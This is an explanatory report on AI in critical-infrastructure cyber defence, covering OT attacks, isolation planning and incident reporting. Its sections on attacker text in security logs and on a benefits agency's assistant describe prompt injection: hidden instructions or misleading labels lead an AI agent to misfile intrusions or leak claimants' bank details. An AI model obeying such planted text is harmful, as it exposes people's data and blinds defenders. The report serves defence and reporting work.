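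The uses that pass these tests today are mostly advisory. Chismon suggests having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts, and a model could also sort alerts, gather the related log entries and draft a timeline. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which introduces joint work with the NCSC, includes hardening systems and improving threat detection among the things AI could do for defenders. Sound measurements of how much AI helps a working security team are harder to find than suppliers' promises, and official advice gives operators no percentage to use in their planning.

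In the invented timeline, if AI cut the queue and assessment from 85 minutes to 10, a response that still needed approval would take 115 minutes instead of 190. With pre-authorisation as well, it would take 55. If AI only halved the assessment time, the original procedure would still take 170 minutes. A utility would then gain more from a meeting to settle who may act, which would require only the attendees' time.

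Operators can measure the benefit themselves by running the tool alongside their analysts for a month and comparing speed and mistakes. Speed is easy to measure, but missed intrusions are much harder because a month may contain only two real intrusions. A tool that misses 30 per cent of intrusions would still catch both about half the time. Staff can plant harmless test intrusions to get more evidence. If the tool catches 50 out of 50, its miss rate on attacks of that kind is probably below about 6 per cent.

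The operator has to write down such a tool's powers before granting them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks and, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, putting resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* offers a format for these decisions. For each AI tool, a leader decides separately what it may read, send or delete, names the person who answers for the decision, and states what would reopen it. For the utility's alert-sorting tool, an entry might allow it to read all security logs and send messages to analysts, forbid it from deleting anything, and require a review after every model change.

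### When the attacker's text reaches the defender's AI

Attackers write much of the text that security tools process. Logs record web addresses, file names, account names and program labels, and an attacker can choose most of these. The laboratory demonstrations in August showed that an AI agent that reads the logs may follow instructions hidden in them.

An attacker may not need an instruction to mislead the model. Harmless-sounding labels that the FBI has found, such as "authorized" and "security-scan", could lead either a model or a tired analyst to file the burst of traffic under routine testing. To guard against both mistakes, the utility keeps a schedule of approved tests in a place outsiders can't write to, and treats any scan not on the schedule as hostile, whatever its label.

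Read-only access reduces the risk, but a model that can still close alerts can help an intruder by marking the intrusion as harmless. It is safer to let the model move alerts up the queue but not close them or move them down, at least when they show any of the six signs. Analysts will then have to read more alerts. If there are too many, they can let the model close a few well-understood types and recheck a random sample of the closed alerts each week.

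The automatic rules should not depend on the model's output. Ordinary software can count failed logins and isolate an office computer, while the model gives the analyst an explanation of what seems to have happened. If a sentence planted by the attacker misleads the model, the analyst gets a bad explanation, but the software still isolates the computer.

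## Keeping essential services running

Operational technology (OT) needs its own procedure, and the people who run the plant have to write it together with the security team. A town can lose its water if software wrongly isolates the controller that runs a pump, whereas one person loses 40 minutes of work if it wrongly isolates an office computer.

An operator's response to an attack can also stop an essential service. In 2021 criminals broke into the office systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025), a guide for operators of essential services, reports that the shutdown idled 8,850 kilometres of pipeline and caused a week of fuel shortages on the US East Coast.

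Plants also keep their equipment for decades. The directorate describes old devices, outdated protocols and long engineering contracts written without security in mind. Operators can't patch many controllers within the three-day federal deadline because they have to wait for a planned shutdown. *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, concludes that the only timeline a plant's owner controls is how long its equipment stays exposed to the internet.

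Water works operators also have different priorities from office staff, since their first concern is safe water rather than stolen data. Locking an account after five wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but in a control room it could shut out the only person able to stop too much of a treatment chemical from entering the water.

### What attackers have done to controllers so far

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that opens valves and runs pumps. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to prepare attacks on a common family of these controllers, the Siemens S7 series (NSA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026).

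The agencies observed attackers searching for controllers that anyone could reach from the internet. The attackers used AI to write scripts from public information and disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. They got into devices that had default or weak passwords, then read and wrote data in the controllers' memory. The sectors they targeted most included water, energy, chemicals and food.

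The agencies warn that unauthorised access could stop a process, defeat a safety interlock, wreck equipment or cause failures at other sites, but their advisory reports no actual harm. They think the attackers were probably exploring and rehearsing for later disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* likewise describes reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. The writes to the controllers are the most worrying detail, because someone who can change a harmless value may be able to change a pump's speed. The agencies offer only possible explanations for the writes, and they don't say how many sites the attackers reached.

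AI reduced the skill and time the attackers needed, but they still relied on exposed devices, known flaws and weak passwords. The agencies therefore recommend ordinary precautions. Operators should take controllers off the internet, protect them with passwords, allow only designated engineering computers to reprogram them, and look for changes that have no matching work order. They should also ask their contractors about remote access, since a contractor may have set up a connection the owner doesn't know about.

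Attackers have disrupted plants this year, though public accounts don't establish that AI agents carried out the attacks. In April, six US agencies said that Iran-affiliated attackers had compromised another make of controller at water, energy and local government sites, as CSO Online's *Iran‑linked PLC attacks cause real‑world disruption at critical US infra sites* (2026) reported. On 26 and 27 July, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Plumb's *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the attack disrupted the utilities' OT. Shea's *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* (2026) reported that it also reached systems in six other states. Minnesota's IT agency knew of no city asking residents to change how they used their water, according to Vicens's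 *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* (2026).

On 3 November, Britain's NCSC forecast AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (*Cyber chief*, 2026). It blames years of "tech on the cheap" for weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) also reports growing use of AI by criminals and by states, including China and Russia, and the prospect of AI-powered ransomware. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that the NCSC considers China the best equipped to carry out an AI-powered attack on this infrastructure.

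Recent hostile activity supports that forecast. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about three-quarters of them. But an incident in that count may be a spy gaining access to a supplier's email, and an "attack on critical infrastructure" need not stop anything physical. Ransomware in a water company's billing system would arguably fulfil the forecast. On that loose reading, it has already come true in the United States, where CISA reported AI-driven intrusions at infrastructure organisations in November. An operator should treat the forecast as a reason to finish its preparations within two years, not as an estimate of the chance that the water supply will fail.

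### Which uses of AI the agencies accept

Some plants now use AI themselves. The main official advice on this is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate published with seven other agencies in December 2025. It is voluntary. It arranges a plant in levels, from the sensors up to the business offices, and gives examples of established and possible uses at each:

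| Level | Example | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Chlorine sensor, valve | Supply data for training predictive models |
| Local controllers | PLC that runs a pump | Small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
| Local supervision | Control-room screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| Site-wide supervision | Store of past readings | Predicting maintenance; recommendations to operators |
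| Business networks | Office computers | Language models and agents that improve workflows or analyse exported plant data |

Operators use predictive models, which learn from past measurements, near the machinery, and use language models mostly in offices. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), partly because these models can produce plausible but false readings.

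The agencies' worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk they list is that the company replaces a part too early. A tool that recommends a chlorine dose belongs on the same level of the table, since it also only advises. But a bad recommendation could make people ill, so the tool needs much stronger checks.

CISA and its partners want a person involved in critical decisions, and they want operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment when no person is involved. They caution that when AI controls a process directly, problems can escalate before anyone notices. Human approval can work for a dose that changes once an hour. A valve that moves every second is too fast for a person to approve each change, so ordinary software or hardware has to enforce its safe limits.

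The principles call for safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, and a way to return every AI-assisted process to traditional automation or manual control. They leave the design to the operator. The safest design puts the final limit in equipment that the AI can't change, such as a chlorine monitor wired directly to a relay that stops the pump. An attacker who takes over the AI can then make it give bad advice but can't remove the limit.

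Fallback also depends on staff who still know how to do the work manually. The agencies warn that staff may lose these skills, and recommend training them to check the AI's output against other evidence, including their own senses. Approving recommendations can also become a habit. An operator who accepts 24 a day will have accepted about 17,500 after two years, and may then accept an absurd one. The utility could have operators write down their own test result and preferred dose before they see the tool's output.

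Under the principles, operators should update their safety procedures and incident plans to cover the new ways the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it. Contracts should let the operator switch AI features off. Buyers should also ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection, because a tool that needs one will fail as soon as the plant disconnects.

### Preparing to run cut off

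In May 2026, CISA began a programme called CI Fortify, named after the Australian one. It asks operators to plan for a conflict in which phone networks, the internet and suppliers are unreliable and attackers already have some access to their plant's network. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA wants operators to be able to operate safely in isolation "for weeks to months". The Australian guide sets a target of three months.

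The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a longer guide that CISA and other partners joined in July, explains how to get there.

The operator decides which customers matter most, such as hospitals, and how much service they need. It then finds the smallest set of systems that can deliver that amount. A water utility might promise 8,000 cubic metres a day instead of its usual 12,000, and decide that it needs pumps and disinfection to do so, but not online billing.

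**Operators should find hidden dependencies.** Plants often share storage, backups, login servers and clocks with the office network. If the control room gets its time from an office server, its alarms may appear in the wrong order after the two networks are separated. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* lists software licensing among the hurdles, because a program that has to check its licence online may not start. Plants also depend on fuel, chemicals and repair crews, which utilities will compete for in a regional crisis.

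**Disconnection points.** The July guide recommends physically separate networks, with no shared switches or servers. It accepts virtual networks, which separate traffic through settings on shared equipment, only as a stopgap. An intruder with administrator rights could reverse those settings but could not physically reconnect a cable. Full physical isolation may be impossible for a utility whose pumping stations communicate over a phone company's lines. The guide advises such operators to treat the line as hostile and encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device.

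**Cut the links in a planned order.** The guide illustrates this with an imaginary electricity company that disconnects in five steps, each with a trigger set in advance. Here are the same steps with triggers and decision-makers invented for the water utility:

| Step | Link to cut | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to the plant | An official warning of attacks on water utilities | Shift supervisor |
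| 2 | Access from office computers on site | A confirmed intruder on any office computer | Shift supervisor |
| 3 | Everything else between office and plant | An intruder with administrator rights | Shift supervisor |
| 4 | Less important links to neighbouring utilities' plants | A neighbour reports an intruder in its plant | Operations manager |
| 5 | All remaining links | An unexplained change to a controller | Operations manager |

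The steps suit a threat that worsens over days. An AI-driven intrusion may set off the third trigger before anyone has acted on the first, so the plan has to let the supervisor go straight to step 3.

The guide recommends testing the whole plan by isolating all vital systems together, because a test of one system can miss what it depends on. Staff should keep a paper copy of the plan. They also need to practise working manually and, in case isolation comes too late, replacing failed systems.

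If a test has shown that the plant runs normally without the office network, the supervisor can also disconnect on much weaker evidence, because a false alarm would mean only a few hours of extra work for the utility. Colonial's precaution, by contrast, was expensive because it stopped the pipeline.

**Reconnecting isolated systems.** Isolated systems miss updates, and staff carry files to them on memory sticks, which can introduce malicious software. The machines that scan those sticks may also be out of date. Before reconnecting, the operator has to patch and check both sides of the connection. If an attacker was inside the plant before the disconnection, staff may have to rebuild controllers from offline copies of their software and settings, so the operator needs those copies and some spare equipment nearby.

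These measures are demanding for a small utility, and CISA describes isolation and recovery as goals for the next few years. CISA has also ended six of its free security assessments for infrastructure operators because of concerns about workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). A utility with little money could start by listing every connection into the plant, then unplugging the office cable for one afternoon while all staff are on site. This costs almost nothing and will probably reveal a dependency nobody knew about.

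### A water utility loses its office network

Suppose the water utility treats 500 cubic metres an hour and aims for 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre. That takes 1,000 grams of chlorine an hour, or 8 litres of a solution containing 125 grams per litre. An ordinary controller adjusts the dosing pump to match the flow. Each hour, a predictive AI tool on the office network uses river and plant data to recommend a dose, which an operator can accept or reject. A separate monitor stops the pump if chlorine reaches 4 milligrams per litre.

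At 2.10 one morning, security software isolates five office computers, reaches its hourly limit and calls the person on duty. She finds an administrator's account creating new accounts, which triggers step 3. At 2.25 she phones the shift supervisor at the plant, and at 2.30 he unplugs the cable to the office. He doesn't need permission, because the plant ran without that cable for two days in a spring test. He would need the operations manager's decision to stop the pumps, so he now wakes the manager.

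The tool's last recommendation, at 1.50, was to raise the dose to 3.4 milligrams per litre because the river was getting dirtier. That could be good advice, the result of a faulty sensor or the intruder's work. The supervisor doesn't have to find out which. He keeps the dose at 2 milligrams per litre, which staff had confirmed by hand the previous afternoon, and sends someone to take a river sample, which turns out to be clear.

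He then tests the isolation by trying to connect from the office to the plant and from the plant to the office. Both attempts fail, as they should. An engineer uses a laptop that has never been on the office network to compare the program in each controller with the offline copy. The programs match, so the ordinary automation can stay on.

Staff now measure the water themselves:

- free chlorine, acidity and cloudiness at the plant's outlet, with handheld instruments
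- free chlorine at two taps in town
- the level in the chlorine tank, with a dipstick
- the level in the town's reservoir, from the gauge on its wall.

The dipstick is a useful check because no attacker can alter its reading remotely. In four hours the tank should lose 32 litres. If it loses 60, the pump is overdosing, whatever the screen shows. If it loses 10, the town is getting poorly disinfected water, and the automatic cut-off won't help because it acts only when chlorine is too high. The operations manager could then close the outlet and supply the town from the reservoir, which holds 12 hours of water, while staff repair the pump.

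If the controller's program had not matched, staff would have run the pump by hand from its own panel and recalculated the setting whenever the flow changed. For example, if the works slowed to 300 cubic metres an hour, the correct setting would be 4.8 litres. Leaving the pump at 8 litres would raise the dose to 3.3 milligrams per litre. The arithmetic is simple, but staff could easily get it wrong in the middle of the night, so the utility keeps a printed table next to the pump.

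Each round of tests takes 25 minutes. Hourly rounds use ten hours of staff time a day, which the utility can manage for a few days with overtime. After three days of normal results, the operations manager cuts the tests to one round every four hours, which uses two and a half hours of staff time a day.

The next problem is chlorine. The plant uses 192 litres a day and its tank holds 2,000, enough for about ten days. The software that orders more is on the office network. The spring test didn't reveal this problem because it lasted only two days. Someone finds the supplier's number on an old invoice and orders by phone. To run alone for three months, the utility would need nearly nine tankfuls. Storing that much in advance wouldn't work, because the chlorine solution weakens with age.

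The office network takes three weeks to rebuild. During that time, the utility's managers deal with the reports that regulators require. The operations manager then approves the reconnection in stages. First, the plant sends out readings through a device that lets no data back in. A week later, suppliers get access, but only for booked visits with an operator watching. The utility's own engineers are the last to get remote access.

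Staff may return the dosing tool to service only after they have replaced its keys, restored the model and its settings from a known-good version, and checked the intruder's access to its training data. For two weeks, operators see the tool's recommendations only after choosing a dose themselves. This gives 336 hourly comparisons, but conditions change so little from one hour to the next that they amount to far fewer independent tests. Two calm weeks are also a poor test of how the tool performs in storms, when the river changes quickly and operators most want advice, so the team also runs it on readings from six past storms. It recommends a sensible dose in five. In the sixth, it recommends far too much because mud had covered a river sensor, and an engineer finds the same mud on the sensor behind the 3.4 recommendation.

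The operations manager returns the tool to service with a narrower role. It may suggest doses between 1.5 and 2.5 milligrams per litre, and an operator has to enter each one. If it suggests a dose outside that range, someone collects a water sample from the river. If two of its suggestions in a week differ widely from the hand tests, the supervisor on shift switches it off.

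## Reporting an incident and sharing what was learned

While the water utility's staff were measuring chlorine by hand, its managers had to work out whom to tell. The law requires some reports by set deadlines. Other reports are voluntary and mainly help organisations that the same attacker may target next. Operators have to plan for both, because an email to a government partnership doesn't meet a legal deadline, and a legal report may not reach the neighbouring utility in time to help it.

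### The JCDC playbook

The main American guide to voluntary information sharing is CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), which CISA developed after exercises with industry. It is written for members of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), but CISA encourages others to use it. The playbook covers attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, but not fairness or risks to life, health, property and the environment. So if an attacker altered the utility's chlorine tool, the utility would tell JCDC about the attack and separately tell the health authorities about any danger to the water.

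Sharing under the playbook has four stages:

1. Before an incident, partners tell each other about malicious activity and trends, and circulate assessments and drafts of forthcoming publications.
2. When a partner finds an attack or a flaw, it works through a checklist and emails the result to JCDC. It can use CISA's encrypted web form instead, and then email a JCDC representative to say so. Organisations outside JCDC can write to the same address.
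3. CISA triages and analyses the report. Its analysts check the information, combine it with other reports, remove identifying details and add what they know.
4. CISA passes the result on to companies, other federal agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners. It may also publish a warning, notify other victims, share ways to detect the attack or work to disrupt the attacker's servers.

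An analyst studying the benefits letter might find that two other agencies had received the same hidden sentence, and that it worked on one release of the model but not the next. CISA could then warn every agency using the older release without naming the first victim.

The checklist has nine headings. The benefits agency could fill them in like this:

| Heading | What the agency could report |
|---|---|
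| Description | A confirmed attack, which the agency saw directly |
| First detection | A caseworker found other people's bank details in a reply; dates of the 60 letters |
| Vulnerabilities | The assistant read strangers' letters and could open any claimant's record |
| Affected AI system | Supplier, exact model release, tools and connected systems |
| People affected | 11 claimants, whose records the assistant exposed |
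| Broader impact | No sign of an intruder elsewhere; caseworkers are replying by hand |
| Mitigations | Record look-up off; a key for one file at a time to follow |
| Attacker | Unknown; the method was prompt injection |
| Technical data | The hidden sentence and what the assistant did after reading it |

CISA accepts incomplete reports and asks how confident the sender is, so the agency could have reported the incident on Monday afternoon, marked the cause as unconfirmed and updated the report after Tuesday's tests. If an intruder may be reading the agency's email, staff should send the report from a system outside the affected network.

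CISA promised periodic updates to the playbook, and a commentary published by CyberScoop predicted updates during 2025. CISA doesn't appear to have issued a revised version, and no public account describes partners using the playbook in a real incident. The lack of public accounts is weak evidence about how much partners use it, since most of this sharing is confidential. NIST staff were still using the playbook's definition of an AI incident in May 2026. The checklist includes questions about agents, but it has no entry for an agent's memory or tool-call log, which investigators of an agent attack would want most.

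### How far a warning may travel

CISA handles shared information under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that the sender chooses. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the definitions:

| Label | Who may see it | What the benefits agency might send |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The original letter and the leaked reply, to two named analysts |
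| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Details of an unfixed weakness, to the supplier |
| TLP:AMBER | The same, plus the recipient's clients who need to know | A working version of the prompt, to a security company that protects other agencies |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | A description of the trick and the repair, to other benefits agencies |
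| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to give an assistant access to one claimant's file at a time |

The labels are a convention that depends on trust. They don't create a legal duty of secrecy, and a label alone won't exempt a document from a freedom of information request.

A cautious sender may choose a label that is too strict. Many small utilities pay an outside company to run their firewalls. If a warning is marked AMBER+STRICT, the utility can't pass it to that company, which would need to act on it. Sending two versions is often better: a short GREEN notice listing what to look for, and a restricted annex for those who need the evidence.

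### What to share about an AI attack

The internet addresses, domains and file hashes that security teams usually exchange wouldn't help another agency recognise the benefits letter. The attacker sent it by post, so there was no internet address or domain to share, and a hash of the scanned page wouldn't match any other scan.

A report is more useful if it includes the wording of the hidden sentence used in the attack, the model release, the settings, the tools the assistant could use, and how often the attack worked. A recipient who knows only that "an AI assistant leaked data" can't tell whether its own assistant is at risk. For poisoned data, recipients need to know where the file came from, when it entered the system, and what effect it had. A hash helps them find exact copies of the file, but not versions that the attacker has reworded.

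In its checklist, CISA asks for the hostile prompt and the response that shows it worked. Both can contain personal data. In this case, the prompt includes a claimant's letter and the response contains five other people's bank details. Before sharing them, the agency should replace the personal data with invented details and check that the attack still works, because a change in wording can change how a model behaves. If the original attack worked on 2 per cent of readings, that check takes about 149 runs on the isolated copy. If the edited letter no longer causes a leak, the agency can describe the attack instead and let a few analysts examine the original on its premises.

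Anyone who sees a prompt that works can use it to copy the attack. The risk is greatest when many organisations use the same product and the supplier hasn't fixed it. CISA asks partners to submit demonstrations that aren't yet widely known through its vulnerability-reporting page instead of the general checklist. A sensible order is to tell the supplier and CISA first, then tell similar agencies how to limit the damage, and publish the exact wording only after a repair, if at all. Attackers who already know the prompt can keep using it in the meantime, so the advice on limiting damage should go out on the first day.

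If the recipient uses AI to sort incoming reports, the shared prompt could also take over that system, as instructions hidden in security logs did in the August demonstrations. The sender should put the prompt in a separate, encrypted file with a plain warning, and give the password only to people.

CISA's ordinary reporting form may not suit these details either. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA introduced a more detailed version on 9 November. The form has categories for malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insiders, and uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. A hidden sentence in a letter doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Operators can also use terms from MITRE ATLAS, a similar catalogue for attacks on AI, in JCDC's checklist, so they could attach the completed checklist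 to the form.

### What the 2015 Act protects

A company that shares evidence of an attack may worry that a customer will sue, a regulator will use the evidence against it or a journalist will obtain it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks. Lawyers call it "CISA 2015", although it is separate from the agency with the same initials. The act lets the federal government collect and pass on threat information, and lets companies share it voluntarily with the government and each other (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026).

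If a company follows the Act's procedures:

- it may share despite other laws that would otherwise forbid it
- it has protection against lawsuits over the sharing
- it doesn't give up legal privilege or its rights in proprietary information
- the government can't release the information under the Freedom of Information Act or use it for regulatory enforcement.

The Act also authorises companies to monitor their systems and operate defensive measures, with some legal protection, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

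These protections cover only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" as the Act defines them, and CISA applies the same limit to AI. The hidden sentence probably qualifies because it shows how an attacker got around a control. A filter that blocks the sentence probably qualifies too. A report that a fraud model has become less accurate, with no sign of an attacker, probably doesn't. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows has no direct connection to the threat. The claimants' bank details would have to be removed whatever label the agency put on the report.

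### The lapse of 2025 and the extensions since

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, which ended on 30 September 2025. It has since kept the law going through short extensions:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | The protections lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress extended them to 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After another gap of a few days, the president signed an extension to 30 September 2026 |
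| September 2026 | A stopgap funding law moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 |

The February extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, so it covered the gaps. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to share a log file couldn't have known that the gaps would be covered.

The Act is still in force but expires on Friday 11 December. On 8 December the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act again (Matishak 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).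 In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections through 2035, citing AI threats as a reason for urgency (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Paul is leaving the chair next year, which may make a longer renewal easier.

A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal, but it gives a company's lawyers more to check. Suppose the water utility wants to send login records from its gateway to 40 other utilities at 10 p.m. With the Act in force, a lawyer has to confirm that the records qualify as threat indicators and that staff have removed unrelated personal information. Without the Act, the lawyer also has to consider privacy and interception laws, competition law, promises in customer and supplier contracts, legal privilege and public-records requests, which may take days.

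Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse in the law, which came within months. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) found that the 2025 lapse had also created legal doubt about taking part in industry information-sharing groups.

The 2025 lapse may have had less practical effect than lawyers feared. Paubox's *CISA gets temporary extension through January* reports that Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's sharing group, said the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among the group's members. The group already had rules and working relationships, so its experience may not apply to a company deciding for the first time whether to send evidence to the government. Weiss still wanted the Act made permanent or renewed for at least ten years.

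An operator can prepare by having its lawyers approve a short list of details that staff may share even if the Act lapses, such as attackers' internet addresses, hashes and the text of a hostile prompt with all personal data removed. Information that a company shares before the Act expires keeps its protection, which is a good reason to send finished reports promptly. Infrastructure operators can also request protection from disclosure through CISA's Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, which is based on a separate law from 2002.

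### Who must report

A voluntary report to JCDC, however thorough, doesn't replace a report that the law requires. The main duties differ in whom they bind and in what counts as an incident:

| Rule | Whom it binds | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover a compromised AI system with no data breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting to CISA | US federal civilian agencies | One hour after the agency's security centre identifies the incident | In force | Yes, if an attacker put the system or its information at risk |
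| CIRCIA | US critical-infrastructure operators that the final rule will define | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Awaiting the final rule | Probably, if the effects are serious enough |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in essential sectors in the EU | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | In force through national laws | Yes, if it could severely disrupt the service or cause considerable harm |
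| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Depends on when the high-risk rules apply | Only if it leads to a harm on the Act's list |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 | Rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Rarely |

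Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022 and left CISA to write the rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. Mascellino reports that the White House was still reviewing it on 10 November. CIRCIA does not require private utilities to report anything until the rule takes effect.

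The 72 hours will run from the moment an operator reasonably believes that a reportable incident has occurred. The 2024 proposal would have covered water systems serving more than 3,300 people. An attack could have been reportable under it without any theft of data, for example if it seriously affected the safety of operations or disrupted services. Many companies objected that this was too broad. The final text isn't public, and Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that it is unclear how much CISA has changed the proposal. A utility near the size threshold therefore can't yet know whether the rule will apply to it.

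**NIS2** is an EU directive that covers sectors such as energy, drinking water, health and transport, as well as central government. Each member state had to turn it into national law by October 2024, and several were late, so an operator has to check the law of each country where it works. An incident is reportable if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption to the service or considerable damage to other people. Because potential harm counts, an operator may still have to report an attacker changing an AI tool's dose limits even if staff notice before anyone follows the tool's advice.

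Article 73 of the EU's AI Act makes the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed and sells it, mainly responsible for reporting serious incidents. An operator that only uses the system must tell the provider about a serious incident immediately, and then the authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights; or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports are usually due within 15 days, but the limit is ten days for a death and two for such a disruption.

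Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before it investigates in any way that alters the system and could hinder later analysis of the cause. This is a reason to choose containment steps that erase nothing, such as saving the system's replies as drafts instead of sending them.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as water and energy supply. Article 73 has little effect until the law classifies a system as high-risk, so an operator's lawyers need to confirm the date that applies to each system. The classification can be debatable. AI that serves as a safety component in the water supply is high-risk, but a tool that recommends chlorine doses for a person to enter might or might not count as a safety component.

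**California and New York.** Neither state's law covers the benefits agency or the water utility, because both laws bind companies that develop the most powerful models. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's list of reportable incidents is short, and tampering with a model's weights or stealing them counts only if it results in death or injury. An attack that steals 80,000 claimants' records through a hijacked assistant would normally fall outside California's law, because the attacker never touches the underlying model. Operators shouldn't expect either law to give them early warning of a compromised model, so they have to write a duty to warn them into the supplier's contract.

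If personal data leaks, other duties apply. The EU's data protection law requires organizations to notify the regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and US states have their own breach laws.

### One clock for two continents

Suppose the water utility's owner also runs a treatment works in Belgium, and both sites use the same dosing tool from an outside supplier. At 8.00 Belgian time on a Tuesday, an engineer there finds that someone has used a stolen key to raise the tool's dose limit. Staff at the American works find the same change at 9.00 Belgian time, in the middle of their night. Staff at each site switch to setting the dose by hand. Nobody drinks unsafe water, and no personal data leaves the company.

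| Belgian time | Belgian works | American works |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, by 9.00 | Tell the supplier and the American works | Check the dose limit; tell the supplier |
| Tuesday, later | Share technical details with other utilities (voluntary) | Send the same details to the water sector's sharing group and CISA (voluntary) |
| Wednesday, 8.00 | NIS2 early warning due, saying whether the company suspects an attack and whether other countries may be affected | Nothing due |
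| Friday, 8.00 | NIS2 notification due, with a first assessment of severity and any indicators of compromise | Nothing due yet; once CIRCIA's rule is in force, a report by 9.00 if the incident qualifies |
| Within 15 days | The supplier reports under Article 73 if it applies and the incident proves serious | No equivalent duty |
| One month after the NIS2 notification | Final report due, with the likely cause and the repairs | Voluntary update to CISA |

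The Belgian duty applies if a false dose limit could have caused considerable harm, and the cautious reading is that it could have. Article 73 probably requires no report, because nobody was harmed and the water supply was not interrupted. If a customer had died, the supplier would have had ten days to report it.

An AI investigation can take weeks, longer than any of the early deadlines allows, but the first reports don't require a confirmed cause. The company should record when it first had good reason to suspect a serious incident and what it knew then. If it waits until engineers have reproduced the fault, the deadline may already have passed.

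Whether an incident must be reported can still depend on its cause. The supplier might later show that a faulty update raised the limit and that nobody stole a key. The Belgian reports would still have been required, because NIS2 covers malfunctions as well as attacks. CIRCIA applies to incidents that jeopardise a system "without lawful authority", so an honest mistake by the supplier would probably fall outside it.

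A real American utility may have more deadlines than this, because one incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition (Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has promised that CIRCIA will fit with existing rules (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)), but operators can't check that until they see the text.

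The company can save work by keeping one dated file of facts and copying from it into every form. It should mark each entry as confirmed or suspected. Authorities in different countries may compare reports, and if two give different start times for the attack, the company will face awkward questions even if both were written honestly. One person should approve all the reports, with a deputy on the other continent so that neither site has to wait overnight for approval.

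### ISACs and the missing AI centre

An operator's best contact for a quick warning is often its sector's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC). ISACs are member groups, mostly run by industry, that collect reports, remove the victims' names and send out alerts. WaterISAC serves water utilities, Health-ISAC serves health organisations, and the Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments. Their staff know the sector, so they can tell a utility which brand of controller an attack affects and what other plants did about it.

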